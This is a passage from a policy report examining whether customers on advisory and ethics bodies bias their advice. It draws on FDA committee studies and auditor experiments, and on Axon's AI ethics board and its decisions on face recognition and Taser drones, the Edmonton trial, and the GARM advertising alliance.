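| To a competitor | 1.20 (1.12 to 1.28), 18 meetings | 1.13 (0.98 to 1.29), 57 meetings |
| To either | 1.10 (1.03 to 1.17), 23 meetings | 1.07 (0.95 to 1.21), 71 meetings |

The two sets of figures are not independent, because the contractor reused 74 of Lurie's 76 meetings. Members with ties to a competitor leaned towards the product, against their apparent financial interest. The FDA took this as evidence that money does not bias the votes. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any drug company may instead be a sign of a generally favourable attitude to industry. If so, the bias comes more from a shared outlook than from a particular contract.

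Ackerley and colleagues counted members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors in both groups, and they treated every kind and size of tie alike. This would have made it hard to pick out the members who advised only the sponsor, in whom Pham-Kanter found the strongest bias. The study also covered so few meetings that its figures for sponsor ties could hide a moderate bias in either direction.

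All these studies also leave out the people the FDA excluded. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, covers the 17 meetings that committees on opioids held between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA's screening led to 15 recusals, and one member with a financial conflict took part under a waiver. A company council without screening could seat people with much stronger ties than any in the voting data.

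### The cost of excluding experts

The direction of the bias depends partly on which ties a researcher counts. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a weak but consistent positive link between conflicts and votes for approval when using the FDA's narrow measure. With a broader measure, the link was negative and statistically significant. The broader measure may include more of the sought-after experts who work for several companies, and they could be harder to impress.

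Cooper and Golec also looked at what happened after Congress passed a law that effectively excluded conflicted members. Average expertise on the committees dropped sharply and votes for approval rose, the opposite of what the law's supporters wanted. Other things may have changed at the same time, including the drugs under review, but the finding fits the concern that people who know less about a product may find it harder to challenge the company's account.

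*Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, a working paper by two economists, reported that expertise and links to advocacy groups predicted votes better than financial ties did. So a member's cause or profession may matter as much as a payment, and a financial disclosure form would probably not reveal it.

*FDA Advisory Committees* (Golec and Cooper, 2015), an earlier report by the same pair, is more favourable to conflicted members. It compared votes with the FDA's later decisions, treating the agency's staff as a reasonable guide to the right answer. Members with conflicts were about 40% less likely than others to disagree with a decision to approve. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because the FDA takes the committee's advice into account and a member who always voted yes would never disagree with an approval. The institute that published the report had a Pfizer lawyer among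 its overseers.

Two decades of research have produced mixed evidence on whether financial conflicts affect committee members' votes, according to *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, 2026), a review of 18 studies. The evidence is much clearer for members of the public who speak at the meetings. Speakers with financial conflicts were consistently more likely to testify in a drug's favour, with odds ratios between 3.0 and 6.1.

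### Patients and doctors as customers

Many of those speakers are patients, who are the closest thing to customers in the FDA's process. Mass General Brigham's *Positive experiences, conflicts of interest dominate FDA drug advisory meetings* describes a study of 1,481 testimonies at 161 meetings between 2015 and 2023. Most speakers supported approval, especially those with conflicts of interest and those who had used the drug or had a relative who had. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025), one of the researchers wondered whether people with bad experiences were going unheard if 99% of these users and relatives were in favour.

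Patients suffer from both the disease and a drug's side effects. By the "who bears the harm" test, the side effects should make them want safeguards, but someone with no other treatment may sensibly accept a large risk, so patients' enthusiasm for a drug does not prove bias.

But sponsors can influence who attends. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a speaker to a meeting and 32 testimonies in which a patient group acknowledged money from a company the hearing could affect. A supplier that picks its happiest customers for an ethics council could likewise get favorable advice without changing anyone's mind.

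The committees also include patient and consumer representatives. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, searched for the representatives' roles in advocacy groups and for the groups' donors. (Kanter published the 2014 voting study as Pham-Kanter.) At 38% of 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one representative was active in a group with pharmaceutical funding. At 11% of the meetings, a representative's group had funding from the sponsor of the drug under review.

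These ties are indirect, and representatives often did not mention them at the meetings. Kanter and Mankowitz measured how common they were but did not test whether the ties affected votes. A customer on a company council could have a similar tie, for instance through a professional association that the supplier sponsors.

Doctors are customers who choose drugs for other people to take, much as police chiefs choose cameras that film other people. The New York Times describes research on doctors who attended two all-expenses-paid symposia on new drugs. Of those interviewed, 85% said such invitations would not influence their prescribing. Their prescriptions for the drugs then nearly tripled, a much larger increase than the national one.

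Doctors seem to notice this risk more in colleagues than in themselves. Only 5% of radiation oncologists in one survey thought gifts might affect them, while a third thought gifts would affect other radiation oncologists. The symposia may also have taught the doctors something useful about the drugs. But the gap between what they predicted and what they did is a good reason not to let a customer member decide alone whether a supplier's hospitality matters.

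### When the paying side changes

When the party paying for a judgement changes, researchers can compare judgements made before and after. Standard & Poor's, which rates how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, charged the investors who read its ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its competitor Moody's had already made that switch, so Moody's ratings of the same bonds offered a comparison.

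Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's when it charged investors. After it switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds that were expected to bring higher fees or had lower credit quality, where a generous rating was worth most to the agency or the issuer.

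The agency had a paying customer in both periods. An overly generous rating loses investors money but can let issuers borrow more cheaply, so the ratings moved towards what the new payer wanted. The comparison with Moody's helps rule out changes that affected all bonds, though it can't show which agency's ratings were more accurate. The evidence also concerns a firm's income rather than an individual member's vote. A company council resembles the later arrangement if its members depend on the company for fees and reappointment.

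### Directors from customer firms

Research on boards of directors comes closer to studying customers themselves, but it mostly measures commercial results. In *Board Expertise*, Dass, Kini and colleagues (2014) studied directors from industries that buy from or sell to the firm's own industry. They considered both the knowledge these directors bring and their possible conflicts of interest. On balance, these directors were associated with higher firm value, particularly where the firm would otherwise have struggled to get information about the related industry.

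A director from a related industry does not necessarily work for a customer. Bommaraju and colleagues studied directors who did and found a similar gain in performance. Both results could arise because successful firms attract well-connected directors. Higher firm value is also a poor measure of safety, since a customer could raise it either by warning of a dangerous defect or by getting a profitable but harmful feature released sooner.

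Ambulkar and colleagues found lower pollution at firms with customer directors. This result may also depend on a director's legal powers, which a customer on an ethics council usually lacks.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Records of votes and board appointments do not show whether a paid tie caused the result or whether the people chosen would have acted the same way without it. Random assignment can separate these explanations. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who can expect to lose the work after reporting high pollution.

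*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 factories, run with the state's regulator. About half the factories kept the usual audit system. For the rest, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

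Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in their smoke, but repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories they audited later polluted less.

This is strong evidence that the usual system corrupted the reports, and the victims were third parties who breathed the smoke. But the new rules were mostly introduced together, so it is hard to say how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved without the repeat measurements. Those measurements work because an engineer can measure the concentration of particles in smoke, but no engineer can check in the same way whether a police force should use face recognition.

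Council members are most like the auditors, who depend on the factories, when a company selects them, pays them and can drop them. A serving police chief already earns a police salary and may not need the company's fee. Choosing members at random from a pool of customers would stop a company from picking its friendliest buyers, but the customers chosen would still want cheap, useful cameras.

### Advisers who admit their conflict

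Disclosure is a milder remedy than removal, since the member stays and everyone else is warned to be careful. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested it in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* by having participants estimate the value of coins in jars. Estimators saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers saw the jars more closely and gave the estimators suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

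Advisers whose goal was accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 when the conflict was hidden from the estimators and about $24 when it was disclosed. Estimators discounted the advice after a disclosure, but too little to offset the higher suggestions. Their average guess was about $14 with unconflicted advisers, $17 with a hidden conflict and $18 with a disclosed one.

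Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the more exaggerated advice. Advisers may raise their suggestion because they expect the listener to discount it, which is the strategic behaviour in Crawford and Sobel's model. Or they may feel free to exaggerate because the listener has had fair warning.

Later experiments show that the result depends on the setting. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) again found that disclosure could backfire. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found no significant effect. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people could trust advice less after a disclosure yet feel more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private.

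Disclosure works better when it leads people to avoid conflicts of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Many who expected to disclose a conflict avoided having one, and their advice improved. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms*, found that disclosure could also reduce bias where advisers had a strong norm of putting clients first.

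A serving police chief can't avoid the conflict without leaving either the job or the council. The other members already know who employs the chief, so disclosing it adds little. Disclosure would help more with facts they don't know, such as a pending contract or a free trip. Because members of a small council meet face to face for years, the social pressure that Sah and colleagues found could be stronger there than between strangers in a laboratory.

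### Questions that never reach a vote

All of the FDA voting studies cover only questions that the agency chose to put to a committee. AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened* reports that about half of new drugs went before a committee in 2010 and only 6% in 2021. Even if the votes on those drugs were fair, they would not show why the other drugs never went before a committee. The wording of the FDA's questions also varies a great deal, and *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* notes that this may affect the answers. The same analysis found that when the FDA approved drugs that its advisers had voted against, it usually did so without reconvening them.

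Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, did not convene its committee on the new Alzheimer's drugs, although the committee's charter calls for meetings when evidence is controversial or complex. Sean Tunis, a former Medicare official, called the decision on covering the drugs probably the most consequential coverage decision in at least a decade. He told a panel covered by AJMC that he doubted a lack of resources was the reason the committee didn't meet. He also recalled that experts would share doubts about a drug in private, but almost none would do so in public. Medicare eventually asked the experts for ratings instead of a yes or no.

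A customer's influence over the agenda could matter more than their vote. A police chief on the council may keep a topic off the agenda by telling the company over lunch that it is premature, and the minutes will not record the conversation. Comparing the votes of members with and without conflicts of interest would not detect this. If a company added customers to its council and published every agenda, a before-and-after study could detect it, although the company might have changed other things at the same time. An experiment could give the same product file to panels with and without a customer and let each panel choose which questions to raise. This would capture the customer's influence during meetings but not in private conversations with the company.

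## Company AI ethics councils: the police customers on Axon's board

The papers of Axon's ethics board offer rough evidence of how customers affect an advisory body. The board included a serving police chief and a serving sheriff, published its working rules, and broke up publicly after four years. In 2019 it advised against face recognition on body cameras. Its police members agreed with the advice, and Axon accepted it. Three years later, the company bypassed the board over Taser drones for schools.

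### Who joined and who refused

The two serving officers had influence beyond their own forces. Vera Bumpers was about to become president of the National Organization of Black Law Enforcement Executives, and Walter McNeil was a former president of the International Association of Chiefs of Police. A third founding member, Jim Bueermann, ran the Police Foundation. The other five members Axon announced worked in computer science, law, privacy or AI policy. By June 2019 the board had grown to eleven members, including the former police chief Kathleen O'Toole.

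Axon has told investors that more than 95% of American state and local police agencies use its technology, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. The forces that Bumpers and McNeil ran were therefore probably both Axon customers.

On the day the board first met, 42 civil rights and civil liberties groups wrote to it. In the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to Axon AI Ethics Board regarding Ethical Product Development*, they made four demands:

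- Axon must never offer real-time face recognition on body cameras.
- The board must put people from heavily policed communities at the centre of its work, including survivors of police violence.
- Axon must pursue every possible way to limit unethical uses of its products, for instance through contracts that let it withdraw a product from a customer who misuses it.
- The board must review all of Axon's digital products, including those that don't use AI.

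The third demand would have put the police members in the awkward position of advising on penalties for forces like their own.

Axon had invited civil liberties and racial justice advocates to join, but most declined. According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), one reason was that some were reluctant to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The groups' letter criticises the lack of community voices but does not mention the invitations, so the advocates' other reasons are unclear.

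Their refusal made the board less balanced than Axon had intended, because police leaders accepted their seats and many of the people most likely to disagree with them did not. The board regretted this and conceded that it was not diverse enough. Axon appointed the first members, who then suggested new ones for the existing board to ratify. In 2020 the board added Wael Abd-Almageed, Danielle Citron and Chris Harris, who had experience with research bodies and civil rights groups (Biometric Update, *Axon increases AI Ethics Board diversity with three new members*). All three resigned two years later.

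Google's short-lived Advanced Technology External Advisory Council closed in 2019 after a dispute over its members, before it had given any advice. Thousands of employees had signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti turned down his seat, and critics also objected to a member who ran a drone company. The dispute was about members' politics and military links, not whether they bought from Google, so the case is a warning about choosing members but offers no evidence about customers as members.

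### Pay, confidentiality and meetings

Axon offered each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each full meeting. That came to $15,000 in a year with two meetings, and the company also paid travel costs. Some members kept the meeting fee, some gave it to charity and others refused it. The board didn't ask its members which they did. For a serving police chief, the fee may matter less than the force's dealings with Axon, which the report doesn't discuss.

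The non-disclosure agreements covered trade secrets and products still in development. Members could discuss a product once Axon had made it public, and they said the agreements had not stopped them from criticising the company. But if Axon dropped a product before release, the details stayed confidential. Outsiders could therefore miss the board's most effective advice, because a warning that led Axon to drop a product early would leave no public trace. They would also miss any case in which police members had argued for a harmful product and lost.

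At its first meeting the board drew up six operating principles, written as promises from Axon:

- Axon would let the board discuss any new AI application or police technology that might carry substantial ethical risks, and would do so before launching it.
- It would tell the board about its tools for overseeing how police used the technology.
- It would explain the logic of its algorithms, their purpose and the ways people might misuse them.
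- It would describe the data used to train each model and its efforts to reduce bias.
- It would list every input an algorithm used when running.
- It would report its measures for data security and privacy.

Employees could take concerns to a company manager outside the AI team's chain of command or to Tracy Ann Kosa, a board member who acted as an outside ombudsperson. None of the principles allowed the board to delay a launch, and none set a penalty for breaking a promise.

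To keep its promises, Axon at first had its staff spend much of the meetings presenting products, which left members little time to talk among themselves. In one case the board learned about a product's development shortly before the meeting where it was supposed to discuss it. Members saw no bad intent in this, and Axon began sending briefings and short videos in advance. It also started to plan meetings around product timelines, so that the board could give advice before a design was too far along.

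In a larger change, Axon asked the Policing Project, a non-profit centre at New York University's law school, to staff the board. The centre drafted agendas, led discussions and reviewed some of Axon's material before members saw it. Axon paid it $20,000 towards its costs. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, was already on the board and later became its chair. The other members had no objection.

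This took much of the control over the agenda away from the company without giving it to the police members. The separation was incomplete, since the centre worked with Axon's staff on the agendas and the chief executive, Rick Smith, regularly attended meetings. The centre also relied on Axon to tell it what the company was planning, so it could decide how much time to spend only on products it knew about.

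### The community as the customer

In early meetings, Axon said it could not dictate its customers' policies or monitor misuse of its products. The board pointed out that Axon already controlled some uses, and asked for products that officers could not easily use in troubling ways and records that outsiders could audit.

The board also told Axon that it had misidentified its customer, which in the board's view was the community a police force serves rather than the force that signs the contract. So when the board assessed a product, anyone proposing it had to name the public safety problem it would solve, because the needs of law enforcement did not count as an end in themselves. The harms to consider included lost privacy, racial disparities, more arrests for minor offences and "mission creep", where police gradually find new uses for a tool.

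For face recognition, at least, the board said that police officials often made the important choices with little public input. It wanted other public institutions to take part before a force adopted the technology. This was its response to an objection a police chief might raise, that elected officials already speak for the community and a supplier doesn't need to.

A weakness of the argument is that residents can't take their business elsewhere, even if they are called customers. The argument did lead Axon to set up a Community Advisory Coalition of local leaders, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). But Friedman later described the effort to change the company's thinking as "a painful struggle", in an interview in MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

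The full board, including the serving chief and sheriff, endorsed the 2019 report and its claim that police forces were not Axon's real customers. One would expect the opposite from members who saw their job as protecting buyers, though it is easier to agree to a principle than to give up a product.

### The advice on face recognition

Axon had a commercial reason to offer face recognition. Cameras were getting cheaper, and the company was turning to subscriptions for software and storage. Real-time face recognition could help it sell those subscriptions, according to MPR News' *Body camera maker weighs adding facial recognition technology* (2018).

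Some members were sceptical from the start. When the board first met, Friedman felt an "extraordinary amount of nervousness" about real-time face recognition on body cameras, he told Route Fifty (*Artificial Intelligence for Policing Stirs Ethics Concerns*, 2018).

The board questioned Axon's engineers and then considered three uses that it expected to be fairly uncontroversial. The first was to identify drivers who had forgotten their licences. The board considered asking for the driver's consent, but people often feel unable to refuse a police officer. The second was to find missing people whose families had added them to a register, which raised the question of whether the police should hold such a register. The third was to spot people on a local "most wanted" list. The board noted that most open warrants in the United States are for minor offences, and that poor people and racial minorities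 are overrepresented in the warrant databases.

The report describes one contribution from the police members. The board wanted to know how often officers had to take drivers to a station just to identify them. The police members asked informally and learned that this might be fairly common. This was useful information that a panel of professors might have struggled to get, but the board still felt it needed a better sense of the scale of the problem.

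The Axon AI Ethics Board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The technology made more mistakes with women, young people and people of colour, and conditions on patrol reduced its accuracy. The board also refused to endorse any version that police could fully customise. It wanted evidence of real benefits first, and an open, democratic decision in each place that adopted the technology.

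The warning went against the police members' apparent interest as buyers, so their agreement carries some weight. But the report does not record what any of them said or how willingly they agreed. A subcommittee worked on face recognition between full meetings. The report names six board members who served on it, including O'Toole but not Bumpers or McNeil. The serving officers may have shaped the advice or accepted what others had prepared.

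The advice was also fairly easy for police to accept. A false match can send an officer to confront an innocent person while expecting a violent one, so a faulty system endangers officers as well as the public. Police and the public are more likely to disagree about a system that works, because accurate face recognition would let a force track people much more easily. The board postponed deciding whether face recognition on body cameras could ever be justified, and said it would return to the question once the technology was accurate and worked equally well for everyone.

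The 42 groups had wanted Axon to rule the technology out permanently. After the report came out, Privacy International's *Real-time facial recognition should never be coupled with body-worn cameras* argued similarly that the technology would turn the cameras from a tool for holding police to account into one for mass surveillance. The report doesn't identify which members preferred to leave the question open. They may have included the police members, the technologists or the lawyers.

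### Why Axon may have agreed

Axon accepted the main recommendation on 27 June 2019. Smith said face matching raised serious ethical concerns (*Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment*, 2019). Axon would not sell it for body cameras "at this time", a qualification that Tech.co's *Police Body Cam Manufacturer Rejects Facial Recognition Software* described as a little unsettling.

Former members regard this as the board's greatest success, and it may well have been. But Axon had other reasons to hold back:

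- Smith had told investors in 2018 that face recognition was not accurate enough for officers to act on, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*. The board's report may have confirmed a decision he was already leaning towards.
- California and Massachusetts were considering bills against police use of the technology, as noted in the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Axon’s Decision to Ban Facial Recognition on Body Cameras*. California's bill dealt specifically with body cameras, so Axon risked building a feature that it could not sell in a large market.
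- The company had told the board that nobody there was working on a face matching product, and camera batteries could not support continuous scanning for a whole shift.

Axon therefore gave up little in the short term by agreeing. The board may still have made a difference by turning the chief executive's doubts into a public commitment, which was harder to drop quietly.

### The vote on the Taser drone

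The Taser-equipped drone began as a tool for police. Axon first raised the idea with the board more than a year before June 2022, according to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022). Officers would use the remotely controlled Taser when they might otherwise use a gun. Members worried that police would misuse it or use force more often, especially in communities they already policed heavily. In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 to recommend against even a limited pilot.

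The board thought Axon might go ahead anyway, so it also set out the controls a responsible pilot would need. It was starting a public report on its deliberations when Axon changed the proposal.

On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop Taser-equipped drones to stop mass shootings. It planned to install them in schools and other public places, alongside cameras streaming live video. The board had never considered this use, and it had warned Axon for years against constant real-time surveillance. Friedman told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith to consult the board before going public.

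Nine members resigned on 6 June. They wrote that they had always understood their role was advisory, and that Axon had rejected their advice before. Their main objection was that the company had rushed ahead without the consultation it had promised. Smith paused the project the same day. He said the announcement had been meant to start a conversation, and called it unfortunate that members had withdrawn before the company could address their technical questions.

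Smith's defence depends partly on what counts as a launch. Axon had announced a plan to develop a drone, not a finished product, and in one sentence of the operating principles it promised only to consult the board before launching a product. But in another sentence it promised a discussion whenever it was "considering" a technology with substantial ethical risks, and a drone that fires a Taser in a school seems to be exactly that kind of technology.

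The resigning members did not say who cast the four votes in favour of the pilot. The documents don't show that the police members did, though that might seem likely because the drone was then a police product. There is also some doubt about how many customers were left on the board, because The Markup described its law enforcement members at the time as former officials.

The resignations don't settle the matter either. Nine people resigned but only eight had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine had voted for it or not voted. The Policing Project gives the board's size as 13 and The Markup as 12. If the board had 13 members, the four who stayed could be the four who voted yes, and the ninth person to resign would be a member who didn't vote. If it had 12, only three stayed, so at least one supporter of the pilot must have resigned, presumably in objection to the school plan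 or to how Axon announced it.

Resigning was the board's strongest form of pressure, and Axon paused the project within hours. However, critics outside the board had also attacked armed drones in schools, so the resignations may not have been the only reason.

Axon remained interested in armed robots after the pause. In April 2023 it said it still saw opportunities for robots that carried less-lethal weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground vehicles for security forces. A spokesman told The Markup that interest in the Taser drone was greatest in areas of public safety where it could save the lives of officers and the public, but that Axon had no product for sale.

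### A successor without police members

Axon announced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council in September 2022. The Markup described it as a panel of academics and community leaders, and its listed members include no serving police officers. Judged by membership alone, the council looks more independent of Axon's customers than the old board did.

The council has less control over its own work than the old board did, though. An Axon executive vice president leads it, whereas the Policing Project drafted the old board's agendas. The council advises on "a limited number of products per year", so its influence depends heavily on who chooses them. In 2023 The Markup found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles on Axon's website. The old board's reports had also disappeared from the site. Axon called the council independent but declined to make its members available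 for interviews.

The new council also replaced the Community Advisory Coalition, according to a shareholder proposal from the Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes alternatives to violence. The foundation said Axon had not sought meaningful input from the coalition either before announcing the school drone. If so, Axon had bypassed both the ethics board and the community representatives, and having more community representatives would not have helped.

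A small council that reviews a few products can still give good advice, and Axon may find it easier to be frank with one that doesn't publish. But outsiders can't tell whether the council has ever opposed a product, and a member who opposed one would have no published rules to cite if Axon ignored the advice.

### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

On 2 December 2025 Axon and the police force in Edmonton, Canada, announced a live trial of face recognition on body cameras. About 50 officers took part. The cameras searched for 6,341 people police had marked with warnings such as "violent or assaultive" or "escape risk", plus 724 people wanted on serious criminal warrants. According to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado, the officers would not learn of any matches, and staff would analyse them later at the station.

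Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, defended the trial as early-stage research, not a product launch. He argued that the technology had become much more accurate since 2019, that oversight was clearer and that police still said they needed facial recognition. He said Axon would tune the system to avoid naming the wrong person, even if it then missed some people on the list, and that a human would check every match.

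Friedman said Axon should publish its evaluations and that police forces and their suppliers should not make this decision alone. He supported the idea of a pilot but thought this one lacked transparency and accountability. In his view, Axon had simply found a force willing to go ahead.

The 2019 report provides a standard for comparing these positions, because Smith says Axon still believes what it said then.

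| What the board wanted in 2019 | What happened in Edmonton |
|---|---|
| Far greater accuracy | Smith reported a significant improvement, but his post gave no error rates |
| Equal performance across groups | Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people |
| Limits on how police can customise the tool | Each force sets its own watch list |
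| An open, democratic decision beforehand | The city's police commission reviewed the plan in September, but Axon and the police announced it only once the trial was about to begin |

The last row is disputable. A police commission is a form of civilian oversight, and its chair, Ben Henderson, said it had no objections because the trial was only meant to collect data. But Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police force's privacy assessment on the day of the announcement. She said the force needed her approval, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The police replied that they had to submit an assessment but did not need permission.

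Smith wrote that Axon was proceeding with "insights" from its Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. He did not say whether the council had supported the trial, opposed it or asked for changes. The results were to go to the Edmonton Police Commission and the police force's Chief's Committee, according to a police statement carried by the Municipal Information Network (2025). Those bodies would then consider further tests in 2026, so the customer's side had a formal role in that decision.

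In April 2026, documents obtained by CBC News showed that the face recognition software came from Corsight AI, an Israeli company, and that a fault had stopped the matching for a week. The police had asked to extend the trial by three weeks, but it was unclear whether they got the extension, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. Henderson expected the force to report on the trial before taking any further action.

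The privacy commissioner was still reviewing the project in mid-April, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argued that the trial had no legal basis, but Henderson disputed this. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), Robertson called the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had observed in Canada.

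Other police customers have been more cautious. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police was testing Axon software that drafts reports from body camera audio, but it said it would not test the face recognition feature, according to Unpublished's *RCMP quietly testing AI-drafted reports from body camera audio* (2026). Police forces therefore do not all have the same interests, and an officer from the Mounties might give an ethics council quite different advice from one from Edmonton.

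Axon has strong reasons to keep Canadian police forces happy. *U.S.-based companies lobby police departments across Canada about body cameras* (Azizi Kashi, 2026) reports that Axon won a contract with Toronto without competition in late 2025 and has lobbied the federal government and several provinces about body cameras. Fear of losing sales to its closest rival, Motorola Solutions, does not fully explain the trial. Motorola told the Associated Press that it could also add face recognition to its cameras but had chosen not to use it to identify people proactively.

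### Did the police seats matter?

The board had police members in 2019, when it opposed a product that, by Smith's account, police agencies wanted. The successor council had no serving police among its listed members in 2025, when Axon began testing the same product with a police force. If customers influenced Axon mainly through seats, one would expect the product to have fared better while police were on the board. Customers may have had more influence through their ordinary dealings with the company, including telling it what they wanted and agreeing to test the product.

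Two decisions six years apart are weak evidence, because much else changed between them. The technology improved, and the 2019 advice had allowed for reconsidering if it did. The successor council may have given Axon sound reasons to run a trial, or raised objections that Axon overruled. Face recognition may also have become politically easier to defend.

Axon's control over what the board reviewed explains the drone decision better than the police customers' seats do. The board voted eight to four against the pilot, so police members did not decide the result even if they cast all four votes in favour. Axon then announced a version for schools that the board had not discussed, and a stricter limit on police members would not have prevented that. Smith said he had gone public partly because he was "catastrophically disappointed" by the police response in Uvalde, and nothing he said suggested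 that a police customer had asked for the school version.

The old board seems to have been weak rather than captured. Its work did not shift steadily towards Axon's sales interests, and most of its members resigned when the company ignored the board's purpose. But milder influence, such as a police member persuading others to soften a recommendation, would not appear in the public record.

Another possibility is that Axon followed the board's advice only when doing so cost it little money. Face recognition fits that explanation, since the company had no product ready to sell in 2019. The best evidence against it is that Axon withdrew a software tool for collecting data from social media after the board objected. The resigning members did not say how much revenue Axon gave up by doing so, or whether the police members had shared the objection.

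## Industry bodies with customers as members: advertising, health care and clearing houses

Axon appointed the first police members of its ethics board and later replaced the board with a council led by one of its own executives. A single company rarely has that much control over an industry body. Customers join as organisations, not as invited individuals, and some founded the body or help to pay for it. They should therefore find it easier to stand up to the seller, but it is less certain that they use that strength to protect anyone else.

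The table lists four bodies in which customers sit beside the companies they pay.

| Body | Sellers | Customers | Other members | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Alliance for Responsible Media (2019–2024) | Social media platforms | Advertisers and their agencies | Trade associations, advertising technology firms | Advertisements beside harmful content |
| Coalition for Health AI (since 2021) | AI and software companies | Hospitals and clinics, some of which also build tools | Professional societies, advocacy groups | Testing and managing medical AI |
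| Clearing house risk committees | The clearing house | Banks and brokers, and the investors they serve | Independent directors, under EU law | Losses when a trader fails to pay |
| Partnership on AI (since 2016) | AI developers | Companies that use AI, such as Mastercard and IKEA | Civil society groups, academics | Good practice in AI |

### Advertisers and the platforms they pay

Most people who use Facebook or YouTube pay nothing, so the platforms' main customers are advertisers. Advertisers worry that their ads will appear next to a racist video and that viewers will connect the two. The industry calls protection against this "brand safety".

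The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), a trade association, launched the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) with 16 organisations at an advertising festival in Cannes in June 2019. WFA's progress report *GARM* (2022) gives the alliance's aim as removing harmful content from digital and social media that carry advertising. Unilever, Mars and Diageo led its formation, according to AdExchanger's *Global Alliance For Responsible Media Will Tackle Harmful Content On Platforms*. The platforms also joined, so buyers and sellers of advertising worked out the rules together.

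GARM's main product was a shared vocabulary, outlined in *GARM*, a guide from the British advertisers' association ISBA. The vocabulary began with a list of content categories, such as hate speech, terrorism and illegal drugs. For each category, a "floor" marked the content that no advertisement should appear beside. Content above the floor was sorted by level of risk, and each advertiser could decide which levels suited its brand. For example, a video glorifying terrorism was below the floor, while an educational film about terrorism was low risk. A toy company might still avoid the film, while a newspaper might advertise beside it.

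Advertisers pressed the platforms hardest in July 2020, when more than a thousand companies paused their advertising on Facebook. Civil rights groups, including the Anti-Defamation League and the NAACP, had organised the campaign, Stop Hate for Profit, because they thought Facebook did too little about hate speech. The boycott did little visible damage to Facebook's revenue, most of which came from smaller advertisers. But in September 2020 Facebook, YouTube and Twitter agreed through GARM to adopt common definitions of hate speech and other harmful content (LBBOnline, *WFA and Platforms Make Major Progress to Address Harmful Content*, 2020).

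GARM had existed for a year by then, so the platforms might have agreed without a boycott. If the boycott did help, outsiders deserve much of the credit. It needed both the civil rights groups, who made the demand, and the customers, whose money backed it.

The main criticism of this kind of framework is that it protects brands and not users. GARM's stated aims were broader. The World Economic Forum, which worked with it, listed viewer safety alongside lower risk for advertisers, and ISBA's guide mentions reducing both the availability of harmful content and the money it earns. But a rule about where advertisements may appear deals only with the money. Removing an advertisement while leaving the hateful post up solves the advertiser's problem without helping the person the post attacks.

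Losing advertising income may discourage people who post such material for profit, but not those who believe in it. Cautious advertisers could also harm the public by avoiding serious news about wars and terrorism, which costs money to produce. The framework sorted content, so it did not cover the platforms' collection of personal data, which helps advertisers target their advertisements.

Advertisers did not always protect their own brands. According to Forrester's *The Curtain Falls On GARM*, researchers found in August 2024 that many WFA members were still buying ad space below GARM's brand safety floor, even though they used brand safety technology from GARM-affiliated firms. The tools may have failed, or the advertisers may have cared more about cheap space than their public commitments suggested.

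### How a lawsuit ended the alliance

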